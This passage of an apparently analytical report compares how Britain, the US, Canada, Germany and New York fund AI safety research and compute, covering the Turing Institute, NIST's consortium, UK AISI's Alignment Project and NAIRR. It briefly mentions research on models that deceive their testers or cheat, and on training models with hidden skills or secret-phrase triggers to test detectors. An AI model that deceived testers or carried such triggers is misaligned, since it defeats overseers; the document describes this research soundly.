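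Safety research has moved towards security. The institute helped to found the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership of government, universities and industry. Its infrastructure team is also writing benchmarks for cyber risks, with standard tasks and threat scenarios modelled on real attacks. These evaluations could reveal dangerous faults in AI tools, but they are designed to help people who defend power grids and water stations. Their stated purpose is narrower than finding out how the most capable general-purpose models fail.

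Health remained on the agenda through the Cardiac Digital Twins mission, whose researchers build computer replicas of patients' hearts. They have applied an automated method to data from more than 55,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large health database, and used over 3,800 digital hearts to study how age, sex and obesity affect the heart's electrical properties. The institute also works with the drug company Roche. The April 2026 review put the health work in doubt because heart modelling is hard to present as national defence work.

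Williamson has since described the mission broadly enough to include civilian work. In a Guardian interview summarised in UA.News' *ATI head Williamson urges Britain to develop its own AI*, he named weather forecasting, agriculture and the detection of disinformation, and described climate problems as part of national security. He also listed healthcare among the fields where Britain should not depend on foreign AI. Researchers can keep much of their civilian work if they can explain how it relates to resilience, though this would be harder for a project on bias in hiring software.

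The government is still interested in AI safety. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists another £120 million for UK AISI in the autumn Budget, more than the Turing's whole five-year core grant. Ministers prefer to fund this work through an institute inside a government department, so the Turing's loss of breadth is weak evidence about Britain's total spending on safety. But less safety research now happens at the Turing, the national institute, where academics had more freedom to choose their questions.

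### NIST's consortium and its six task groups

Membership of NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium grew from about 200 organisations to more than 280. Members include state and local governments, non-profits, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to the trade news site MeriTalk (2026). NIST did not have to bargain with founding universities. The AI companies in the consortium could help develop guidelines for measuring their own models.

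There are good reasons to include these companies, since they know more than anyone else about how their models work and NIST wants members to contribute expertise, products, data or models. An organisation applies with a letter of interest and then signs a cooperative research and development agreement, which lets a federal laboratory and an outside partner share staff and equipment but does not let the laboratory pay the partner. A large company can easily spare an engineer for this, but a university department may have to find the salary itself, so the terms favour members with money even though they are the same for everyone.

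NIST has not publicly shared records of its AI consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much influence the companies had, whether they weakened or improved the guidance, or how much good work the universities did. By contrast, anyone can read which of the Turing's rules its reviewers objected to and how much defence income it has.

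On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the body the NIST AI Consortium. It was acting on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025, which recommended that the consortium develop a measurement science that would "promote the development of AI". Six task groups now do the work:

- **Testing and verification** writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards that then enter a process led by the private sector.
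- **Annotation for AI risks and validity** builds a tool kit for assessing the risks and impacts of AI, for use in ARIA, an existing NIST programme.
- **Evaluation and measurement methods** looks for gaps in the science of evaluation and decides which matter most.
- **Bias and generative AI limitations** works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. It aims to help intelligence analysts use language models with confidence.
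- **Documentation cards** prepares templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
- **Chemical and biological security** shares methods for measuring and evaluating AI relevant to these fields.

NIST kept the members, who must sign an amendment accepting the changes but don't have to reapply. It also kept some of the earlier work, though its announcement does not list which projects continue. It restarted the chemical and biological group, which must have stopped at some point. Because of the missing records, outsiders cannot see when it stopped or who made that decision.

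NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name and made AI innovation and adoption, including the use of American technology, explicit goals. The research topics changed less than the language, and most of the groups still work on testing, risk or security. Research on evaluation methods is useful to people with very different politics. None of the six groups lists loss of control or models that deceive their testers as its subject, although the evaluation group could study either.

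US CAISI, not the consortium, decides which frontier models the government tests, under separate agreements with developers. A company could influence the consortium's methods without being able to stop a particular test, and the reverse is also possible.

### Who can end a line of research, and how fast?

Canada and Germany put more people between a minister and a research project. The table compares their designs with the two above, using the funding terms from the previous section.

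| | Who can end a line of research | How they would do it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Institute | The trustees, under pressure from EPSRC and ministers | Closing projects to meet grant conditions or secure the next grant | 78 projects within about a year of the new constitution; a new programme three months after Kyle's letter |
| NIST AI Consortium | NIST, following administration policy | Changing the task groups and amending members' agreements | As soon as NIST decides; the 2026 changes came within a year of the AI Action Plan |
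| Canada, through CIFAR | The researcher, or CIFAR when a chair comes up for renewal | Changing subject, or refusing renewal | At once for the researcher; up to five years for CIFAR |
| German university centres | The researcher, or the centre's leaders for shared staff and projects | Changing subject or reassigning posts | At once for the researcher; governments must settle Tübingen's money again after 2028 |

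In Canada, a minister who disliked a professor's work on AI failures could not easily stop it without breaking the ten-year agreement with CIFAR. The minister could offer the institutes more money for commercialisation, as Ottawa did in 2026, and hope that people would move to that work. This form of control is slower and weaker, and the professor remains free to turn the money down, although doctoral students and engineers on short contracts may not be.

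In Germany the constitution protects freedom of research, and neither of the governments that fund a centre can cut its budget without the other noticing. But the constitution mostly protects professors. A centre's leaders can decline to renew a junior researcher's contract, and constitutional freedom does little to help someone who loses a post this way.

The most important difference is what a funder has to do to stop research. At the Turing, the trustees had to satisfy a funder before it would release the next payment. In Canada and Germany, a funder who wants to stop something has to act, and then explain why, while the research continues. This is much harder than refusing new money because the funder has to break an agreement.

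Systems that are slow to change also protect weak research. The founders' vetoes made the Turing hard to change for eight years, and EPSRC's panel thought this harmed the national interest. If nobody can close an institute's failing projects, it will eventually have no room for new ones, including work on safety.

### Should politicians steer public research?

Politicians who want more control over research can point to the Turing's early record. Taxpayers funded the institute, but its founding universities had more control over it than the public did. EPSRC's panel found it difficult to understand how the institute had used its core funding, and auditors could give only "limited assurance" on its use of grants, partly because staff had not completed timesheets consistently. Some academics believed individual universities could have run its programmes, though the panel also heard the opposite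 view.

The think tank Centre for British Progress wanted a much more radical change, arguing that the Alan Turing Institute should be "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up", according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from 'ground up', says think tank* (2025). An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) supported the overhaul and cited complaints that the institute had failed to prepare the government for major technological developments, a serious charge against a national AI institute in the years after ChatGPT. If academics choose their own subjects and most of them miss the largest development in the field, a minister has some reason to intervene.

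Defence is also a public need. An electricity company that faces hackers benefits from researchers who can work with secret data, which few universities are equipped to do. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British arm, told the BBC that the new focus was a good idea, but Palantir sells software to the armed forces and so has a commercial interest in it.

Government steering can also help safety research, as it did when Norway set research themes. NIST could restart work on chemical and biological risks by announcing it. Kyle could have asked the Turing to test the most capable models and publish the results. Because governments can also steer institutes towards safety, an argument against steering needs more than an objection to the choice of defence.

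The turn to defence proved fairly stable, despite the common objection that ministers come and go faster than research projects. Kyle had left the department by that autumn, and Britain had a Burnham government by November 2026 (Research Agenda, *UKRI, transformed*, 2026), but the policy survived both changes because UKRI's reviewers had made it their own recommendation. The staff had less stability. In less than two years they went through a mass closure of projects, a change of subject and three chief executives, counting Girolami.

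The more serious problem is whether the Turing can give impartial advice. EPSRC's panel thought a national institute should be independent so that government could trust what it said. The Turing now works closely with the defence and security services and needs the government's approval to prosper. Its researchers may still be willing to report that a military AI system is unreliable, but the people who receive that report will also influence the next grant. Kyle's letter, as quoted in the press, concerned subjects and leadership and did not ask anyone to change a finding, but it could still make people cautious.

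This matters less if researchers can get funding elsewhere. A university scientist whose project the Turing drops can apply to UKRI, but UKRI is also bringing its spending closer to government priorities. In *One year of leading UKRI* (2026), its chief executive, Ian Chapman, describes its new five-year strategy as "matching the money to the mission". Advancing knowledge remains one of the mission's three equal parts, so researchers can still propose their own subjects. From October 2026, a separate part of the budget for "strategic government and societal priorities" concentrates on larger and longer grants, according to Innovate UK's *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI*. UKRI is also testing whether its own staff can reject some applications before outside experts see them.

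The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Kyle ran when he wrote his letter, sponsors UKRI. The National Audit Office found that the department has begun to take a more active role in UKRI's work, according to Computer Weekly's *UK falls behind on supercomputing amid slow investment, NAO warns*. UK AISI, the other large public source of money for AI safety, is part of the same department. A British safety researcher can therefore apply to several public funders and still depend on one minister's priorities. In Germany, that researcher could seek funding from a federal ministry and a state government, which may be run by different parties.

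## Safety grants from government institutes to universities

UK AISI tests models itself and also pays universities to do safety research. Its largest grant scheme, the Alignment Project, funds research on how to make AI systems do what people intend and keep them under human control. UK AISI opened the scheme in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 the total had grown to over £27 million, for 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

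UK AISI shares the cost with many partners, including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, CIFAR, Australia's AI Safety Institute, UKRI, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, another British state funder) and philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contribute, so some of the money comes from companies whose models the researchers might criticise.

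### Who sets the questions and picks the projects

UK AISI's alignment team wrote the research agenda. The team sketches safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and looks for steps that nobody yet knows how to support. UK AISI expects that researchers in existing fields can treat many of these gaps as well-defined problems. For example, computer scientists who study the difficulty of computation can study how someone can check an answer that they could never have worked out themselves.

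Applicants had to address one of two challenges: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, or designing systems that don't try. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorted the detailed problems by discipline, so that researchers could find those in their own field, and also invited ideas from outside the list. The institute's team wrote in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that it deliberately chose areas it thinks other safety researchers underrate. This is a good use of public money if the team is right, but a small group inside one government institute shaped the whole competition.

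UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out the selection process:

1. Applicants described the problem and their approach in up to 500 words, with a list of expected outputs and a short budget.
2. UK AISI staff called research sponsors judged these outlines on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity to deliver.
3. Each shortlisted applicant worked with a sponsor for about four weeks to improve the proposal.
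4. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the final decisions.

UK AISI had allowed about a week for the first stage. According to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it then received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101. Its staff therefore rejected about seven in eight applications before the independent panel reviewed the rest. The panel and board funded 60 of the 101.

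A group of outside experts also advises on the fund's direction. One of them, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won a grant. Another, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, sits on OpenAI's board, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. UK AISI promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards, but its application documents do not name the panel or board members, so outsiders cannot check how it did this.

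### What winners receive and what they may publish

Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and £27 million across 60 projects averages £450,000 each. Recipients can also request cloud computing, and Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025) mentions up to £5 million of it. UK AISI can assign an alignment researcher to discuss ideas with the team throughout the project, usually in monthly calls. Instead of a grant, for-profit companies may receive venture capital in exchange for shares.

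UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states that grant winners are normally paid monthly in arrears, after reporting on milestones, so the university has to cover salaries first. The university owns any intellectual property, but the Alignment Project gets a free, permanent licence to use it and to pass that right on to others. In principle, companies in the project's coalition could therefore use unpublished code from the funded research.

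UK AISI does not guarantee the right to publish. It told applicants that it would decide on any restrictions case by case, depending on the type of project and the funder, and advised them to clarify any requirements with the funder before releasing results. Formally, this gives researchers less protection than METR has at Anthropic, which cannot veto METR's findings. The difference may matter little for work on mathematical proofs, but researchers looking for ways to make commercial models misbehave would want written terms before starting.

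At the end of the project, the team submits a report, which UK AISI checks against the agreed outcomes. UK AISI accepts papers, code, experiments and prototypes as outputs. UK AISI did not promise in the application documents to publish the reports, so the public may learn about a project only if the researchers write a paper.

### What the projects study

The funded work is mostly theoretical. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of rules and incentives to AI. They want to model how a system's behaviour adapts to its users over time. They will also study what happens when designers choose what an AI system remembers and forgets, a control they don't have over people.

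At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. Current optimisers produce good models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and a colleague have developed one whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The project will test whether it works at a meaningful scale and whether researchers can use that predictability to steer training towards safer models.

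LawZero is building a system called Scientist AI with two main components, one that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it deceives people or pursues aims of its own. Another part of the system tracks where web data came from and how much to trust it.

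Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta, one of four Canadian winners, is studying failures that are too rare for ordinary tests to find. A tester who runs a model 10,000 times without a failure can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A model that fails once in 10,000 times and answers ten million questions a day would fail a thousand times a day. Jiang plans to adapt statistical methods that other fields use for rare events, which could let people compare models that all pass the usual tests.

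It is too early to judge the fund by its findings, because UK AISI and CIFAR announced these projects as plans, without results. UK AISI recommended that most projects last six to 24 months, so the longest could run into 2028.

### Smaller British schemes and the Canadian programme

UK AISI had already run two smaller schemes. It announced the Systemic Safety Grants at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 and set them up with UKRI to fund research on the systems and infrastructure in which AI operates, such as hospitals, banks and energy grids. UK AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* gave priority to concrete, actionable proposals. Twenty projects received seed grants of up to £200,000, according to UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*.

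The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025 with £5 million for research on AI security, including misuse, cyberattacks and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Its selection process was similar to the Alignment Project's, with an outline followed by a full application prepared with a sponsor. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, applicants had to propose research that would not happen without the money. UK AISI encouraged people rejected by both schemes to apply to the Alignment Project.

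In Canada the state institute leaves much of this work to CIFAR. Catherine Régis and Nicolas Papernot direct the Canadian AI Safety Institute Research Program there, which had sixteen projects by February 2026, according to Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. Four of them belong to the Alignment Project and receive C$165,000 each for a year, with a possible second year. Besides Jiang's, they are:

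- Zhijing Jin's attempt to use game theory to prove limits on how badly groups of AI agents can behave
- Linglong Kong's test of whether further training while a model is in use can reliably correct cheating and deception
- Yonatan Kahn's use of simulated particle physics data, whose underlying structure is known, to check what a model has really learned

The other twelve projects are Catalyst Projects or part of Solution Networks, which aim to produce practical remedies. CIFAR has started networks on fake evidence in court and on linguistic inequality.

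| | Alignment Project | Systemic Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Canadian awards in the Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Over £27M | At most £4M (20 × £200,000) | £5M | C$660,000 for the first year |
| Size of grant | £50,000 to £1M | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | C$165,000 a year, about £90,000 |
| Subject | Alignment and control | AI in infrastructure and society | Security of AI systems, misuse | Alignment |
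| Projects | 60 | 20 | At least 25 if UK AISI spends it all | Four |

### Can companies pay without steering the research?

One objection to the Alignment Project is that AI developers help pay for research on their own products. UK AISI's application guidance allowed companies a say in selection. Under the guidance, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", and the final decisions follow these reviews. Anthropic and AWS were already funders when UK AISI published this rule.

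OpenAI joined later, with £5.6 million, or about 21% of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's money does not influence the selection process and only lets the fund support more of the projects already vetted. The order of events supports this, since Geoffrey Irving, then UK AISI's chief scientist, posted an appeal for another £13–17 million after his team had reviewed the applications and found about 100 that were very promising. The charity Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer OpenAI's grant.

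Less is known about the other companies. UK AISI did not say in its February announcement whether any of them scored applications or which funder paid for which project. The money may be less pooled than it seems, since UK AISI told applicants that their contract would be with "the funder(s)" and that limits on publication could depend on who was paying. CIFAR's four awards all went to researchers in Canada, which is normal for a Canadian funder but shows that a partner can support a particular group within the fund. A company might do the same with subjects it likes.

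A fund like this puts a public body between the company and the researcher. A professor applies to the government, discusses the work with UK AISI and doesn't need to please anyone at OpenAI. As far as the published figures show, no single company pays for most of the fund, so a company that objected to one paper could not easily end the programme. This is much better than a direct grant from the company under study. It resembles the common fund proposed in Tech Policy Press, except that companies contribute voluntarily.

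Because contributions are voluntary, the institute has to ask for money again whenever it wants to expand. Irving's appeal shows how much it needed donors, since the extra £12 million raised by February was nearly half of the fund. UK AISI also depends on developers for early access to their models. It would be in an awkward position if a grant holder published something that one of these companies hated, even if the company never mentioned its contribution.

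The research topics reduce the conflict of interest, because a company has little reason to suppress a theorem about incentives or a better optimiser, and may well profit from it. Jiang's work could be less welcome to companies, because better estimates of rare failures would make it easier to show that one company's model is worse than another's. The fund also invited proposals on evaluating models that might try to deceive their testers, according to UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*.

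OpenAI's reasons for giving suggest a subtler influence. It argues that developers are uniquely placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, and that outsiders are well placed to explore conceptual and theoretical ideas. This is partly true, but the division of labour suits OpenAI, since outsiders would work on theory while its own staff studied its models. The fund's agenda also leans towards theory, although UK AISI's team had its own reasons for wanting this and had written the agenda before OpenAI joined.

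The arrangement seems sound for OpenAI's money but unproven for Anthropic's. UK AISI could resolve most of the doubt by publishing who paid for each grant and barring companies from scoring applications.

### Does a security institute narrow the subject?

Some researchers may worry more about the government than about the companies. UK AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, and UK AISI lists national security leaders on its advisory board. The UK government launched the Challenge Fund a month after renaming the institute, and presented the fund as a way to "strengthen UK defences". Even the Alignment Project's two challenges refer to risks to "our collective security".

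The projects look much less like defence work, and none of the seven described above has an obvious military purpose. They cover economics, learning theory, mathematics and cognitive science, and UK AISI accepted non-technical proposals that fitted its priorities. Researchers in many countries could apply. UK AISI paid a Stanford team to study optimisers, which a security agency that wanted only useful tools for Britain would probably not have done.

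The narrowing affects which harms the grants cover. Researchers who study bias would struggle to qualify for any of the three British schemes, except perhaps the systemic grants, which the institute designed before it changed its name. They would have a better chance in Canada, because CIFAR treats linguistic inequality as an AI safety problem. In March 2026 it announced over C$1 million for what it called sociotechnical challenges in AI safety. CIFAR is a charity with its own academic directors, which may explain part of the difference.

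There is a good argument for the British choice, since other funders, including UKRI, can support work on discrimination, while few public bodies were paying mathematicians to work on loss of control. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the year before the fund opened. UK AISI's initial £15 million was more than that, and ARIA was spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme.

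### Projects or lasting groups?

If a researcher costs £100,000 a year with overheads, the average Alignment Project grant pays for one person for four and a half years, or two people for a little over two years. That is enough for a professor to hire a small team and produce several papers. UK AISI recommended only four to six months for projects it funds directly, which is hardly enough time to recruit someone.

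Other rules favour short projects over permanent groups. Recipients can't spend the money on training or on equipment meant to last well beyond the project. They can use it to support a doctoral student, but not for a full four-year degree. UK AISI ends the agreement if the lead researcher moves to another university, so a young academic who takes a better job may lose the grant. These conditions are fairly common in project funding, but they make it hard to build a new field in universities that have few alignment researchers.

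A regular series of competitions could make up for this. In February UK AISI promised that applications for the next round would open in the summer. It has since closed applications and now says in *The Alignment Project*, without giving a reason, that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants. The 41 shortlisted teams that missed out in the first round, and anyone who had prepared a proposal for the summer, have to wait for a scheme with unknown terms.

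The fund also lost some of the people behind it. In June, researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and the alignment start-up Timaeus founded a non-profit called Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). They have since renamed it Resolution, and Irving is its chief scientist, according to 80,000 Hours. The founders argue in *Resolution (fka Sequent)* that no large organisation in the field concentrates on theory, which is close to the reasoning behind the fund's agenda. It is unclear whether their departure contributed to the cancelled round, but grant holders had been relying on that team for mentoring.

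In July, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $160 million to Resolution, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). That is about £119 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own grant, or more than four times what the Alignment Project shared among 60 teams. Resolution can offer researchers a career in alignment theory, which a university can't do with a two-year grant. The public fund may still have helped by introducing economists and physicists to the subject, some of whom may later work for Resolution or a developer.

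The Canadian awards are smaller but fit better into permanent research groups. Three of the four winners already hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs and receive the safety grant in addition. At C$165,000, the grant is more than the average chair receives in a year, so it can pay for a serious change of research direction. When it runs out, the professor can continue the project with money from the chair. By contrast, most winners of a British grant will have to find another funder interested in the same problem.

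## Shared computing for public researchers

A professor with a safety grant also needs computers to run experiments. A few grant schemes, including the Alignment Project, offer cloud computing alongside the money, but most public researchers have to apply for a compute allocation, which is time on a shared computer. Providers usually measure it in GPU-hours. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the kind of chip that trains and runs most AI models, and a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one chip.

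### Why safety work needs so much computing

An AI agent that succeeds at a task once may fail the next time, so testers have to run it repeatedly. To reliably tell a model that misbehaves in 5% of runs from one that does so in 10%, a tester needs more than 400 runs of each. Long tasks make this expensive because an agent normally rereads the record of its work at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), an agent reads 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 5 million tokens, over 100 steps. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the reading, although developers often charge less for text the model has just read.

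Safety researchers also train models with known flaws, such as hiding a skill or misbehaving when they see a secret phrase, to test whether a detection method finds the flaw. The method's score means little unless they test it on many flawed models and some clean ones. In a sample application in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), one training run takes about 500 GPU-hours. At that rate, training forty models would take 20,000 GPU-hours, though adding a flaw to an existing model can take far fewer.

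Researchers who examine a model's internals need its parameters on a machine they control. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which is more than an 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100 chip can hold. The researchers then record the numbers that the model's layers produce as it processes text. If one layer produces 8,192 two-byte numbers for each token, a billion tokens will fill about 16 terabytes of storage, and large models have dozens of layers.

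GPU time is enough for this work on open-weight models. Outside researchers with only black-box access to a commercial model need credits to query it, and GPU time does not give them access to its internals.

### How an American researcher gets an allocation

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the main American programme for sharing AI computing. NSF started it in January 2024 as a pilot due to end in January 2026, and is now making it permanent, Government Executive (2026) reported. NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, according to *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). The award pays for coordination, user support and a web portal, while supercomputing centres and companies own the chips.

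Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, describe the application process:

1. A researcher at an eligible organisation in the United States writes a proposal of up to three pages, with an estimate of the hours or credits needed. Most resources have no citizenship requirement.
2. At least two reviewers assess each proposal, in roughly monthly rounds.
3. A committee matches the successful proposals to machines or services, and may reduce the amount.
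4. The researcher hears within three months and then needs one to three weeks to get set up.
5. The team must use the allocation within 12 months, send short progress reports and a final report, and make its results openly available.

Smaller start-up allocations last up to three months, and reviewers decide on them within two weeks. An evaluator who waits three months for a full allocation will often end up testing a model its developer has already replaced. The delay matters less for someone studying a detection method.

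The NAIRR Pilot's instructions for its first call, in 2024, required that "all project results must be open and publishable", which gives researchers good protection. UK AISI's alignment grants carry no such guarantee.

Independence from the companies is weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the providers of model credits, and every provider has a representative on the matching committee. An applicant who wants only government-funded machines can ask to stay hidden from the private partners. An applicant who wants credits to test OpenAI's models can't, so OpenAI may learn of the project before it starts. It is unknown whether any company has used its seat to block a critical study.

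NSF's priorities have also changed. The 2024 call put safe, secure and trustworthy AI first and named testing and interpretability among its aims. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* lists language model safety among the subjects of the first awards. By 2026, one of six focus areas combined "interpretability, security and trust" with AI methods for scientific discovery. The other five covered subjects such as automation, simulation and training. Benchmarking existing models for security and trust is still one of the suggested uses.

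NSF says the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects, but it does not say what share of them concerned safety or evaluation. The programme posts the title and abstract of each award, so an outsider could make a rough count.

### What a typical allocation would buy

Two early awards are typical in size. A New York University researcher received 50,000 GPU-hours on Delta, a machine in Illinois, for work on AI vision models, according to NYU Tandon. A University of Utah researcher received 20,000 hours on the same machine to study language model compression. Michael and Middelkoop present two example applications, one for 50,000 GPU-hours plus time on another type of chip, and one for $16,000 in OpenAI credits.

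For the cost of a large agent evaluation, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led from Princeton University, is a useful guide. In 2025 its researchers reported spending about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks. The $16,000 in credits compares with this as follows:

- Cost of one run: $40,000 ÷ 21,730 = $1.84
- Runs the credits would buy: $16,000 ÷ $1.84 = about 8,700
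- Share of the whole evaluation: $16,000 ÷ $40,000 = 40%

A year's credits would therefore cover only three or four of the nine models in one such evaluation at the average price. They would also buy too few runs to rule out the rare failures that Bei Jiang is studying in Alberta. If longer tasks made each run ten times as expensive, the credits would buy about 870 runs, just enough to compare two models on one question.

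GPU-hours allow more runs. Suppose an open-weight model needs eight chips and can serve 16 agents at once, each working for two hours. An allocation of 50,000 GPU-hours would keep the eight chips busy for 6,250 hours, enough for 6,250 × 16 ÷ 2 = 50,000 runs, which is more than twice the size of the Princeton evaluation. Eight-hour tasks would reduce that to 12,500 runs. The figure of 16 concurrent agents is an assumption, and a large model that reasons at length would complete fewer runs, but the allocation is still generous for a university group.

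Academics can test open-weight models thoroughly on a typical computing allocation, but they need a larger gift of credits or a grant to test commercial models as thoroughly.

### Larger machines in Britain and Europe

Dahan and colleagues list federally supported machines that include 1,360 H100 or similar Nvidia chips at five centres, along with many older chips. Running continuously, the 1,360 chips could supply about 12 million GPU-hours a year, enough for about 240 awards of 50,000 hours each. Scientists in other fields use some of the same machines, so NAIRR gets only part of that time.

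Britain has concentrated more of its chips in one place, the University of Bristol, where Isambard-AI opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips at a cost of £225 million. Isambard-AI is the largest part of the AI Research Resource, a national service that also includes the Dawn machine in Cambridge. Public researchers can apply to use the service for free. In 2023 the government promised UK AISI priority access to it. This helps the government's own testers, but academics may have to wait behind them when the machines are busy.

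The EU's AI factories combine supercomputers with technical support and training. The EU and its member states share the cost, and by October 2025 they had chosen 19 sites. One of them uses JUPITER, a machine at the Jülich research centre in Germany with about 24,000 Grace Hopper chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI. University researchers can apply, but governments designed the factories mainly to help start-ups and smaller companies build AI products. A safety group can therefore apply to use much larger machines in Europe than in the United States, though the European programme has a more commercial purpose.

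### How New York paid for Empire AI

Empire AI now has ten member universities and research institutions, and its money has come in stages. The state's 2024 budget created a package of over $400 million, according to New York Governor's Office's *Empire AI Consortium to Make NYS a Global Leader in AI*. The next year's budget added $90 million to buy more computing power, widen access within the State University of New York (SUNY) and bring in three new members. The published sums are:

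| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| State capital grant, 2024 | $250M |
| SUNY funding, spread over ten years | $25M |
| Founding institutions and private donors | Over $125M |
| Further state capital, 2025 | $90M |
| Sum of the above | Over $490M |

The state now puts the total at more than $500 million but gives no breakdown of the difference. New York's taxpayers supply about three-quarters of the total. The governor's office has not said how the $125 million is split between the founding universities and the donors.

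The main private donors are the Simons Foundation, which funds scientific research, and Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg LP. Neither builds frontier models, but both have influence within the consortium. Secunda chairs its board, and the Simons Foundation's Flatiron Institute is a founding member whose scientists use the machines. Secunda also led the donors who gave $30 million for a new AI testing centre at Binghamton University, according to *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton* from the New York Governor's Office.

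Simons money paid for the first machine, Alpha, which started in 2024 and has supported more than 130 projects. The New York Governor's Office's *$40 Million to Launch Empire AI Beta Supercomputer* reports that a state development board approved $40 million for the second, Beta, in June 2025. Beta came online in August 2026. The office's *Expanding Access to Academic Research* reports that Beta is 11 times as powerful as Alpha for training models and 40 times as powerful for running them. The gain in running models matters more to people who test agents, since they use most of their computing to run finished models.

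More than 300 projects were waiting to use the Beta computer when it opened. It cost about $133,000 per waiting project, although it will serve many others during its life. The governor called it the most powerful academic research computer in the country, but her office published no chip count, so the claim is hard to check.

Governor Kathy Hochul broke ground on Empire AI's permanent centre in Buffalo in November 2026, and the state expects to finish it by the end of 2027. She named lung cancer diagnosis, weather modelling and speech therapy for children among its uses, according to WXXI News' *Ground broken for Empire AI site on UB’s North Campus* (2026). The consortium's computing director has mentioned "more trustworthy AI systems", but the state has not published what share, if any, goes to safety research. Smaller SUNY colleges joined through partnerships in January 2026, which the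 New York Governor's Office's *Expanding Access to AI for the Public Good* describes as mostly courses and staff training, with some research.

| | US: NAIRR | UK: AI Research Resource | EU: AI factories | New York: Empire AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1,360 H100-class chips at five centres, older chips and company gifts | 5,448 Grace Hopper chips in Isambard-AI, plus Dawn | 19 sites; about 24,000 Grace Hopper chips in JUPITER | Beta, with 11 times Alpha's training power; no chip count |
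| Cost | $35M over five years for the operations centre; machines paid for separately | £225M for Isambard-AI | Shared by the EU and member states | Over $500M in total; $40M for Beta |
| Who may apply | Researchers and teachers at US organisations, sometimes companies | UK researchers | Start-ups and smaller firms, and also researchers | Researchers at the ten members |
| Place of safety research | Part of one of six focus areas | Priority access promised to UK AISI | Industrial use is the main aim | Members choose |

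### NSF asks the states to buy the computers

NSF now wants other states to copy parts of this design. On 31 July 2026, in *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026), it announced about $100 million for regional consortia. It expects to make about ten five-year awards of $4 million to $12 million each, with no more than one per state or region.

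NSF will pay for engineers, training and coordination, but not for computing. Each consortium has to raise the money for chips or cloud services from its state, universities, companies or donors, and the computers must remain available for the full five years. This lets a small federal budget achieve more, but it favours places that already have money. A region without a major donor or state funding can apply for a planning grant, but that doesn't cover computers either.

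The hubs exist to speed up scientific discovery with AI, and NSF's measures of success cover scientific results, trained people and new infrastructure, but not safety research. However, each consortium will decide how to allocate time on its machine, so a hub could reserve hours for model evaluation. The first applications were due on 4 November 2026 and the next are due a year later.

New Jersey's new supercomputer shows how such a consortium might raise the money. The state is putting in $25 million of a total of more than $125 million, according to WBJB's *Governor Sherrill Launches NJ Supercomputer Initiative to Drive Innovation* (2026). Chris Malachowsky, a co-founder of Nvidia, and his wife Melody are giving $75 million. The IT company SHI International is investing another $25 million, and its work includes designing, hosting and running the system. All eight of the state's research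 universities will take part and plan to contribute money each year. Private money makes up about four-fifths of the announced total, compared with roughly a quarter at Empire AI, even counting the universities' own contributions there.

### Computing as a gift from industry

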